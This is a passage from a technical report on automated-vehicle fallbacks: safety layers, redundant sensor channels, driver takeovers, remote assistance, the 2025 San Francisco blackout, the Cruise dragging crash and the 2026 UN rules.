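2. If the action is unsafe, the safety layer sends back the constraint it violates, such as the position of the missed obstacle.
3. The learned system calculates a new action, and the safety layer checks it.
4. If the new action is also unsafe, the safety layer brakes.

The car therefore carries out only actions that have passed the check, or the verified braking. This allows the car to keep driving without a second full driving system. But recalculating takes time. If it takes 0.2 seconds, a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 6 meters during the delay, so the safety layer has to start while braking would still work 6 meters farther on.

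The 2026 design also lets the safety layer use some learned outputs. According to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards prohibit this because an unverifiable output could undermine a verified guarantee. They argue that it is acceptable when the outputs come from functions independent of the one being guarded. In their example, the safety layer uses lane detection to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only release the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignore the rest. It may not use a function that feeds the main obstacle detector, since one fault could then disable both the detector and the safety layer.

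They define two functions as independent if neither passes information to the other. This definition is too weak for learned components. Lane detection and obstacle detection may both depend on the same camera or the same earlier layers of a network, and a single network produced both in their own test. Low sun could then cause the system to miss a truck and misplace the lane markings at the same time.

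The paper does calculate what happens when both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone endangers the car, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. With both faults present, the probability of danger is

- f₁ with the original safety layer;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ if the safety layer uses the learned lanes;
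- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 20%, 56% and 92%. The researchers describe the added risk as marginal. That is true if the two faults rarely coincide, but with a shared network, how often they coincide would have to be measured.

### BMW's framework for a Level 3 car

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in highway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW built the safety argument for the system, using simplified examples with illustrative figures.

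In normal driving, the performing channel is a "comfort channel" that combines data from all the sensors. Three further channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, each track objects separately and check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. Together they act as a voting checker. In the simplified design, the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request one. The production car has a more complicated version, which switches to a safe backup trajectory when two or more safety checks fail.

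The voting greatly reduces the testing needed. In the main example, testers stage 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. It would be rash to conclude that the first sensor never fails, so Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2),

which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails when at least two sensors fail:

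p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

To reach the same estimate by testing the complete car as a black box, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

A vehicle stopped between two lanes partly blocks the car's path about once every 50 hours of driving. To keep the risk of a fatal crash from this cause below one in a billion hours, the car must fail to react no more than once in 2 million encounters. Staging 2 million encounters is not feasible, but with three equally good, independent channels, about 2,450 encounters without a miss would be enough.

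All these savings depend on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background. Suppose this makes both sensors miss the same pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters. The vote would then fail about ten times as often as calculated. The 1,000 test encounters that support the low estimate would probably not reveal the error, because there is a 90% chance that they would include no such double miss.

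BMW looks for shared causes of failure and models them explicitly. It trains the three channels on separate data sets. For each hazardous scenario, engineers run staged experiments to find which conditions, such as the car's speed or the angle of the blocking vehicle, affect each sensor. They enter these conditions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. A computer then draws many random encounters from the model. If a condition impairs several sensors, they get worse together in the simulation.

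The engineers also record the distance at which each sensor detects an obstacle, not just whether it does. This gives them information from every encounter, including the great majority in which nothing fails.

In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for all of a human driver's traffic-jam driving. In the simulation, the car's speed affected the risk most, so the engineers limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. This reduced the risk without changing the sensors.

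This method is much better than multiplying failure rates, but it can only include shared causes that somebody has thought of. Werling and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate how failures depend on one another when they are so rare, and they publish no measured rate of joint failures for their three channels. Ferreira and Fallahi warn that their formula for combining sensor scores does not give a probability, and that common causes need a separate model.

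ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict safety requirement between two redundant channels built to a lower integrity level, but only if each channel could meet the requirement alone. No perception channel can, since each occasionally misses something, so BMW builds all three of its channels to the original, higher level.

### How much evidence a rarely used backup can gather

Backups are hard to test in service because they are seldom needed. By the 3/n rule used for test encounters, 300 consecutive fallbacks without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. BMW's formula gives 1/302, or 0.3%, but that is an average estimate, not an upper limit.

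A fleet with three fallbacks a day would take 100 days to collect 300 of them. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 fallbacks, or 27 years. Any software update that changed the fallback's behavior would weaken the earlier evidence.

Fault injection is the best way to find errors in the switching logic, because engineers don't have to wait for real faults. In a simulator or on a test track, they cut a cable, freeze an image or delete an object from the detections, and check whether the backup takes over in time. They can repeat this thousands of times, at the worst moments and in combinations that a fleet might not experience for decades.

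But the results apply only to the faults that engineers inject. Suppose these represent 95% of the faults on the road, and tests show that the backup fails in fewer than 0.1% of such cases. The backup could still fail in all of the other 5%, which are untested, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.1%. The 300 real fallbacks are stronger evidence about the overall rate than any number of injected faults.

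Injecting faults into one channel can also remove the dependence between its failures and the other channel's. When Bansal and colleagues deleted the vehicle from Apollo's detections, the lidar algorithm still had clear data on it. On a real road, whatever caused the main system to miss the vehicle might also have affected the lidar. Their runs are good evidence that the car brakes in time once the safety layer has detected an obstacle, but they don't show how often both layers would miss one. A more realistic test would alter the scene, for example with simulated fog, and leave each channel to detect the obstacle or miss it. BMW's approach lies in between, since it injects errors drawn from a statistical model, and these are correlated to the extent that the model includes their shared causes.

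### Guidance from standards bodies

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on switching and supervision, and also has one subclause on redundancy, ensembles (several models whose outputs are combined) and diversity, and another on designing AI systems with statistical evaluation. Its planned successor, TS 22440, was still in preparation in spring 2026. The third part of TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples of application, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026.

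ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also gives examples of architectural measures. Werling and colleagues point out that it assumes engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for each AI component. That translation is the hard part for a car with several imperfect channels, and BMW developed its framework largely to provide a way of doing it.

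### End-to-end driving

Most of the patterns above compare channels at an internal interface, such as the list of detected objects, but an end-to-end network may not have such a list.

Comparing the paths planned by two end-to-end networks is a poor way to detect failures, because the paths may differ and both be correct. For example, one path may pass an overturned truck on the left and the other on the right. Averaging the two would steer the car into the truck, and a monitor that treated every disagreement as a failure would cause many needless stops.

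Regulators have begun to discuss the problem. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper to the UN group working on automated driving rules. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan says end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less because they depend less on high-definition maps. It is concerned that outsiders have little insight into how such a system reaches a decision, that its behavior is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

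If a car records its sensor data and the exact version of its network, engineers can replay a crash and vary the scene to find out what changes the outcome. This makes the failure easier to reproduce, but it may not reveal why the network learned to behave that way.

An end-to-end network can also produce extra outputs that can be inspected. TransFuser++, the driving network that Bansal and colleagues used in 2026, supplies object detections and lane estimates along with its driving commands. The safety layer could read these but could not send constraints back, because the network has no input for them. The researchers had to use a different planner to test the half of their design that sends constraints.

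Such outputs can mislead a checker. A network may list the truck among its detections even though the part that chooses the path doesn't use that detection. Under the rule in Perception Simplex, the safety layer stops braking as soon as the main system has detected the obstacle, even if the car is going to hit it. In a modular system, this leaves the decision to a planner that has received the detection, but in an end-to-end network there is no guarantee that the detection affects the choice of path.

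A checker for an end-to-end system should test the network's path against obstacles detected by a separate channel. Like Pek and Althoff's verifier, such a checker works with any planner. It also requires no knowledge of how the network works internally. The separate channel needs its own perception, and the car needs a backup that can produce a safe path when the checker rejects the original. A developer who removes the internal interfaces to save money would have to spend some of the savings on the additional perception and backup.

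## Drivers and remote staff as fallback

A car can also fall back on a person, either a driver in the car or someone in an operations center. People can often make sense of a scene that a learned component has misread, even one that a second network would also misread. But they take seconds or minutes to respond, and the car has to stay safe in the meantime.

What the car must do while it waits depends on the person's role:

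| Role | What the person does | What the vehicle must do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the car | Takes over the driving on request | Keep driving, then stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond |
| Remote assistant | Gives the ADS information or advice | Keep driving or wait in a safe place, and stop safely if no advice arrives |
| Remote driver | Steers and brakes over a radio link | Stay safe until the driver connects, then be ready to stop if the link fails |

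### Asking the driver to take over

Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an automated lane keeping system issues a "transition demand" when it needs the driver to take over, for example because of roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It suspends any films or other distractions on the car's own displays and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't take over, it performs an MRM, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

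At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 meters in those 10 seconds. An in-lane stop takes another 9 seconds. The ADS must therefore be able to drive for 19 seconds after issuing the demand, about twice as long as if it had braked immediately. If the demand follows a sensor failure, the car may also have to slow down while it waits.

A transition demand doesn't help with a sudden obstacle. A car at 30 meters per second reaches an overturned truck 100 meters ahead in 3.3 seconds, so the ADS has to brake or swerve itself. If its detector has missed the truck, the ADS issues no demand.

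Most drivers respond to a takeover request well within 10 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. A meta-analysis in the review found an average of 2.72 seconds, although individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. In another, older drivers who were reading needed 4.33 seconds.

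Some drivers take much longer than average to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in non-critical situations. The takeover times of the older drivers who were reading had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If these times followed a lognormal distribution, which is often used for data with a few very large values, about 1.2% would exceed 10 seconds. A fleet that issued 1,000 takeover demands a day to such drivers would then have to start about 12 stops itself, even if no driver were asleep or ill.

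Takeovers in real cars can look much faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases at four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably faster because they were supervising test vehicles and already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

A takeover can be unsafe even when the takeover time is short, for example if the driver grabs the wheel after 2 seconds and swerves into an occupied lane. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites earlier research showing that the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation also matter.

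Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when the period is unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. This would suit drivers better than a fixed period, but the prediction would probably depend on another learned component that monitors the driver. Road conditions may also leave too little time for the buffer.

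In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changing the UN rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an automated driving system without enough time to hand over to the driver would have to bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition instead. The system could also take back full control from a driver who was not controlling the vehicle safely.

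### Advice from a distance

Driverless vehicles can request help from remote assistants. In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) and other companies described what their vehicles do while they wait for a response. Aurora's trucks remain under the control of the ADS, and if nobody responds, they perform a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that its ADS keeps driving and resolves most requests itself before an assistant responds. If the connection fails, the car looks for a suitable place to pull over.

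European Union rules for fully automated vehicles also keep the driving task with the ADS. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, notes that under the 2022 regulation a remote intervention operator "shall not drive" the vehicle.

Delays matter less when remote staff give advice than when they steer. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 30 meters per second travels 7.5 meters in 250 milliseconds. That delay would be a serious problem for someone steering around a pedestrian, but it hardly matters for someone judging whether a road is closed.

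The companies say that their ADS rejects unsafe advice. This check is weakest when the advice matters most, because the ADS often requests help with a scene it cannot judge. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case from a federal investigation in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information. The car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

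The same report found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often their assistants intervene. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its assistants should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. That is the right test, and it has to include the times when no assistant is available.

### Driving over a radio link

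A remote driver needs a fast and continuous connection. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 9 meters at highway speed but only 1.3 meters at 10 miles per hour. Tesla wrote in its letter that its staff may take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and may then drive it at up to 10. A delayed command is less dangerous at these speeds, but the car still has to respond safely if the connection fails completely.

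Brettin and colleagues examined that case in May 2026, using roadworks as an example. An automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD, and a remote driver takes over to steer it through. Partway through, the connection drops and the remote driver can no longer control the car. The backup is then the ADS, which cannot be relied on to stop the car safely because it was not designed for construction sites.

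A more reliable radio link would make this rarer, but developers don't control cell towers or how many other people are using the network. Braking alone is not enough either. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers studied a remotely driven car that brakes in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They judged the maneuver unsafe under their assumptions, even when the car braked no harder than a human driver might.

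Brettin and colleagues therefore propose a separate ODD for teleoperation, their term for both remote driving and remote assistance. It contains only conditions in which the vehicle can perform an MRM without the link. This gives four operating states:

| State | What happens if the link or a needed part fails |
|---|---|
| The ADS drives inside its ODD | The vehicle performs an MRM |
| A remote operator drives or assists inside the teleoperation ODD | An onboard system performs an MRM without the link |
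| The ADS drives outside its ODD | Undefined, because no system can be relied on to stop the vehicle safely |
| A remote operator drives or assists outside the teleoperation ODD | Undefined, with an unreasonable risk |

(The ADS itself doesn't need the link to drive, so in the first state losing the link alone need not end the trip.)

The vehicle should use only the first two states. When the ADS approaches the edge of its ODD, it can hand over to a remote operator if the teleoperation ODD covers the conditions ahead. Otherwise, it has to start an MRM before it leaves its ODD. At the edge of the teleoperation ODD, the operator can hand control back to the ADS if it can handle the conditions, or the vehicle can stop.

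The vehicle enters one of the last two states if it crosses an edge without detecting it. A remote operator could also take the vehicle across deliberately, which the researchers advise against. They suggest that emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster, might justify an exception, but say this needs further study.

They give the example of a highway with a limit of 80 km/h. The ADS can drive there only in dry weather, while the onboard stopping system also works in rain. If it starts to rain, a remote driver may take over, since the car could still stop by itself. Neither system can handle snow, so the car must stop when snow begins. The authorities might not allow the car on that highway in winter.

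With this approach, engineers no longer have to prove that the radio link meets an automotive safety integrity level, because the vehicle can stop on its own if it loses the connection. They may still want to measure network coverage to avoid frequent stops, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

The drawback of Brettin and colleagues' rule is that remote driving can no longer extend the vehicle's range to every place that is too difficult for the ADS. They also concede that the onboard stopping system would be Level 4 automation, which some developers hope to avoid by using remote drivers. Still, stopping in roadworks is a narrower task than driving through them, and a simple system with its own sensors, like Safe Halt, might manage it. The rule is sound, and it should also apply when the link works but nobody is free to answer.

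### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could cross, then waited for the answer.

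This caused few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual volume and responses slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Its later filing reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of needing outside assistance. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. These figures don't give a failure rate for dark signals, because some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

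The delays hindered emergency services, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters had to move another car at the substation where the outage began, and a third car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Stopped cars also delayed public transit vehicles, one of them by 41 minutes.

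Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. That stopped new trips, but the cars already on the streets still had to get off the road.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' cellular connection. Waymo instead blames the backlog of requests. If that is correct, a check of the radio link would not have revealed the problem, because the cars could reach the operations center but its staff could not keep up.

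Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the lights are off. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

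These changes should prevent a repeat of the failure. They would help less in an earthquake, when debris could block streets and raise questions that a blackout marker would not resolve. They also remove a check that Waymo introduced as a precaution. Waymo has not disclosed how often assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how many mistakes the check prevented.

Koopman told Fortune that the outage exposed an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, denied that the event was exceptional, telling Axios that California "loses power all the time". She also argued that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco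 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

San Francisco's agencies want the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood said Waymo should be able to add staff quickly in an emergency, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo said in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator to address. The critics have the better case, because power failures are foreseeable and a simple calculation shows how quickly requests can overwhelm the staff.

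### How a queue forms

Suppose (with invented figures) that remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute but 60 arrive. The queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 30 minutes,

(60 − 40) × 30 = 600 cars are waiting.

The last car in the queue waits 600/40 = 15 minutes for an answer, even though each member of staff works as fast as before. If requests then drop to 20 a minute, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog. If the operator had stopped the surge after 10 minutes, only 200 cars would have been waiting, and the last would have waited 5 minutes.

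The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In a real fleet, a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as more cars stop. But stopped cars can also block others and cause more requests.

On an ordinary day, the same staff would seem ample. Suppose the fleet has 6,000 cars and each sends a help request once every five hours. That makes 20 requests a minute, half of what the staff can handle. If the requests are independent, more than 40 arrive in the same minute only about once a month, and the staff soon catch up. If a power failure then causes 2,000 of the cars to each send one extra request every 50 minutes, the total rises by 40 requests a minute to 60.

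Sharing a small staff works because cars rarely need help at the same time. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. In a power failure, many cars need help at once, and the shared staff become a common cause of failure across the fleet, just as a shared power supply can disable two channels in one car. According to the SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed its answers to first responders on the hotline.

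Extra staff would raise the limit, but a larger emergency or a larger fleet could still exceed it. An operator can also reduce the number of cars on the road. Zoox wrote in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This works best if the operator acts early, because cars that have already stopped in traffic may need help to leave.

The most dependable remedy is for each car to limit how long it waits. With a limit of one minute, the staff in the example could still answer about 40 of the 60 requests that arrive each minute. The other 20 cars would have to proceed safely or leave the traffic lanes by themselves. Without that ability, the time limit would achieve nothing. (Restarting a car that has completed an MRM is a separate decision.)

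Regulators have only begun to address this. According to a 2026 proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft UN rules on automated driving mentioned remote functions 19 times but defined only remote termination, which disables an ADS from a distance. Ergonomics experts had already warned the UN's working party on automated vehicles not to assume that remote handling was a viable backup, according to the same source.

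In October 2026, the United Kingdom suggested first agreeing on definitions and then possibly developing requirements for how an ADS must perform when expected remote support does not arrive. Such a requirement could set the longest time a vehicle may wait in a traffic lane for an answer. Testing a single car would be easy, since testers would only have to leave its request unanswered. To test a fleet, they would have to leave hundreds of requests unanswered at once, probably in simulation, and see whether all the cars can find somewhere to go.

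## After the stop: whether the vehicle is safe and how it moves again

Most technical work on fallbacks ends when the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin knew of no earlier study of how an automated vehicle returns to normal traffic from an MRC. This gap matters because a stopped vehicle is not always safe, so it cannot always wait until it is convenient for someone to collect it.

### Is a stopped vehicle safe?

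A 2,000-kilogram car traveling at 30 meters per second has 900 kilojoules of kinetic energy. Once it has stopped, it has none and can't run into anyone. While it stands still, it doesn't need steering, planning or perception, so a faulty detector can do no harm. Stopping also gives remote staff, mechanics or the police time to deal with the problem.

However, other traffic is still moving. If a car of the same weight hits the stopped car at 110 km/h and the two stay locked together, the stopped car's speed jumps by 55 km/h. If the car in front had been driving at 84 km/h instead, its speed would have jumped by only 13 km/h, and the collision would have released about one-eighteenth as much energy.

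Even when drivers are very reliable, a stopped car remains at some risk because so many of them pass it. At 1,500 vehicles an hour, 500 approach during the 20 minutes that the highway car was assumed to stand in its lane. The invented figure of 100 serious crashes per million such stops therefore corresponds to one serious crash for every 5 million approaching vehicles.

Some of those vehicles may be partly automated themselves. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an investigation into vehicle automation involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which resulted in 15 injuries and one death. A robotaxi's hazard lights are less conspicuous than the lights on a fire truck.

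Ordinary cars break down in traffic every day, and driving on without perception would be worse than stopping. These points show only that stopping is the better of two bad options, not that the MRC is a safe state. Brettin and colleagues quote ISO/TR 4804, the withdrawn technical report, which described an MRM as a transition "between minimal risk conditions". Under that wording, a vehicle can go from one MRC to another, so it may move again after its first stop.

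A stopped vehicle can also endanger people elsewhere by delaying emergency responders. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that none of these cases definitively harmed anyone. That is weak reassurance, because it is very hard to prove that a patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived three minutes earlier. A hazard analysis that counts only collisions would miss this risk.

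Passengers may be stranded too. In the middle lane of a highway, getting out may be more dangerous than staying in the car, and a wheelchair user may be unable to get out at all. If a remote worker is free, they can call the passengers and tell them to keep their seat belts on and wait.

Whether an MRC is acceptably safe depends on where the vehicle is stopped, how long it stays there and who needs the road. The ADS can measure the vehicle's location but can only estimate the other two factors.

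### The Cruise crash

The best-documented failure of a fallback involved a driverless Chevrolet Bolt run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in San Francisco on the evening of October 2, 2023. California's Department of Motor Vehicles described the crash in its order suspending Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise described it in a recall filing with the federal road safety regulator. Cruise also commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

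A human driver in the next lane hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the Bolt's path. The Bolt had detected both the other car and the woman but had not slowed down in anticipation. It braked too late, hit her at about 19 miles per hour (30 km/h) and stopped with her underneath.

If the car had stayed there, the crash would have been a serious collision that another driver started. But the car's next action depended on the type of collision its software registered. According to Exponent, the ADS had the woman's position wrong at the moment of impact, so it registered a side impact instead of a frontal one. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over out of traffic.

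A wide-angle camera on the left side still showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The ADS briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so the planner's input included no pedestrian. The Bolt pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters), reaching about 7 miles per hour. It could have gone up to 100 feet. By Exponent's account, it stopped early because its diagnostics detected a wheel turning abnormally and classed this as a mechanical fault. The woman survived with severe injuries.

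| Stage of the fallback | What it needed to know | What the ADS had registered |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the collision | Where the woman was at impact | A hit on the side of the car |
| Choose a response | Whether the car could move without hurting anyone | A side impact, so pull over |
| Plan the path | Whether anyone was in or under the car's path | No pedestrian |
| End the maneuver | Whether the car was doing harm | An abnormal wheel |

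Only the stage in the last row involved no perception of the surroundings, and it was the only one that helped the woman. The perception system had lost track of a person, and the fallback then treated the lack of a detection as evidence that nobody was there. This could have happened with the actuators, computers and radio link all working perfectly, and a second planner or a spare steering motor would not have prevented it.

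The official accounts of the crash indicate that stopping was right and that the fallback added harm by moving the car again. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) instead lists the crash among its examples of harmful stops, saying that the car "came to a sudden stop", causing more harm.

The case also complicates any simple ranking of stopping places. In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith proposed that, at a minimum, the vehicle should stop outside the active travel lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. By that standard, a person trapped under the car prevents it, and the expected MRC was to stay in the lane. The car followed a generally sensible preference because its perception system could not detect that an exception applied.

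A rough calculation shows how strict the rule after a collision should be. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car, and assume that moving then always causes a serious injury. Suppose that waiting five minutes in a city lane adds 10 serious crashes per million stops compared with waiting at the curb (an invented figure). Ignoring the ordinary risk of pulling over, moving is the better choice only if

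q < 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000.

A figure that low would not be justified for any car that has hit something it cannot account for. The car should stay where it is until a person has looked, unless it faces a more immediate danger, such as fire or an approaching train.

Developers could build this in with virtual objects like those of the Keio researchers, whose simulated car assumes an obstacle wherever it can't see. If a pedestrian disappears from tracking close to the car, the software could place a virtual pedestrian under the car and block all movement. This would sometimes leave a car standing in a lane for no reason, perhaps because a pedestrian had walked behind a parked van. That is acceptable for the few minutes it takes someone to check the cameras.

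Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay stopped after such a collision. In the recall filing, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company never returned to driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### Counting bad stops

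Tandon and colleagues collected publicly documented incidents from news reports, a legislative hearing, a court case and city records. Their table has 11 entries from 2022 to 2026. They assigned each to perception, planning or control, or to two of these:

| Failure type | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control and planning | 3 | Unplanned stops in travel lanes that blocked buses and streetcars |
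| Control | 2 | About ten robotaxis that stopped together in the North Beach neighborhood of San Francisco |
| Perception and planning | 2 | A car that stopped near a shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance |
| Perception and control | 2 | The Cruise dragging |
| Perception | 1 | Cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
| Planning | 1 | Cars that pulled over in bad weather and partly blocked a ramp |

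Perception is involved in five of the 11 entries, planning in six and control in seven. These totals are weak evidence of which part of a car fails most often, because Tandon and colleagues classified the incidents from outside, mostly from brief public descriptions, and the boundaries between categories are debatable. For example, they attributed the North Beach stoppage to control, but Cruise blamed an overloaded wireless network at the time.

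One entry covers repeated stops over many months, another concerns a delivery robot that blocked a fire truck, and two describe cars that kept driving when they should have stopped or stayed put. The full number of bad stops is certainly far larger than the number of entries, since Waymo alone reported 1,593 long stops during the December 2025 power failure.

In Austin in 2024, several robotaxis detected severe weather and pulled over, as their safety response required. Nobody reported a defect, and most regulators would want them to leave the road in a storm. But some stopped where they obstructed traffic, including on a ramp, and reduced how far ahead human drivers could see. A planner that scores a stopping place only by its distance from moving traffic will miss this kind of problem. The planner also needs data on what the place is used for, which a map can supply for ramps and fire stations.

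Emergency scenes are harder because no map shows them in advance. Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognize police officers and firefighters, understand gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from people at the scene. This would help if the car's perception is working, but a car that has stopped because its perception is unreliable shouldn't rely on the same cameras to tell an officer's signal from a pedestrian's wave. A mechanical or electronic way for responders to release and move the car would be more dependable. In the Austin shooting, responders had to steer the car away themselves.

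None of these collections includes the miles driven, so none gives a rate. The rise from 55 to 74 reports in San Francisco does not show that robotaxis became worse, because the fleets were growing and responders had more reason to record incidents. A fall in reports would not show improvement either, since fleet size and reporting habits both affect the count.

Even when the miles driven are known, the rate of a rare event is very uncertain. If a fleet has one dragging incident in 10 million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 1.8 million miles to one in 400 million. Cruise's estimate of one in 10 million to 100 million miles is narrower than a single crash could support, so it must rest on further analysis or assumptions. Obstructive stops are common enough that their rate could be measured much more precisely if operators had to report every stop, its location and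 duration, and the miles driven.

### What the 2026 UN rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and draft Regulation 185. Both use the term mitigated risk condition, and a draft amendment summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex of GTR 26. "Mitigated" is a weaker term than "minimal" because it means that the risk has been reduced, but not necessarily to the lowest available level or to one that is low enough.

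According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The proposed guidance treats hazard lights as optional. It also accepts a stop in either a traffic lane or a parking spot, so two vehicles could both comply even though one is far more exposed than the other.

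Other provisions narrow the choice somewhat. In April 2026, SAE International objected to draft guidance that held some driving features to a lower standard than others. The rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, a person who can take over, from features that don't. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes SAE's position that, after leaving the ODD, both kinds must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. The words "aim to" matter because a car with failed side sensors may be unable to reach such a location safely.

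A separate paragraph covers unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under the guidance that GlobalAutoRegs describes, ordinary interactions, such as slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn, don't count. It is harder to say whether a ten-minute stop in a traffic lane counts when the ADS has failed, and an approval authority and a fire department might well disagree.

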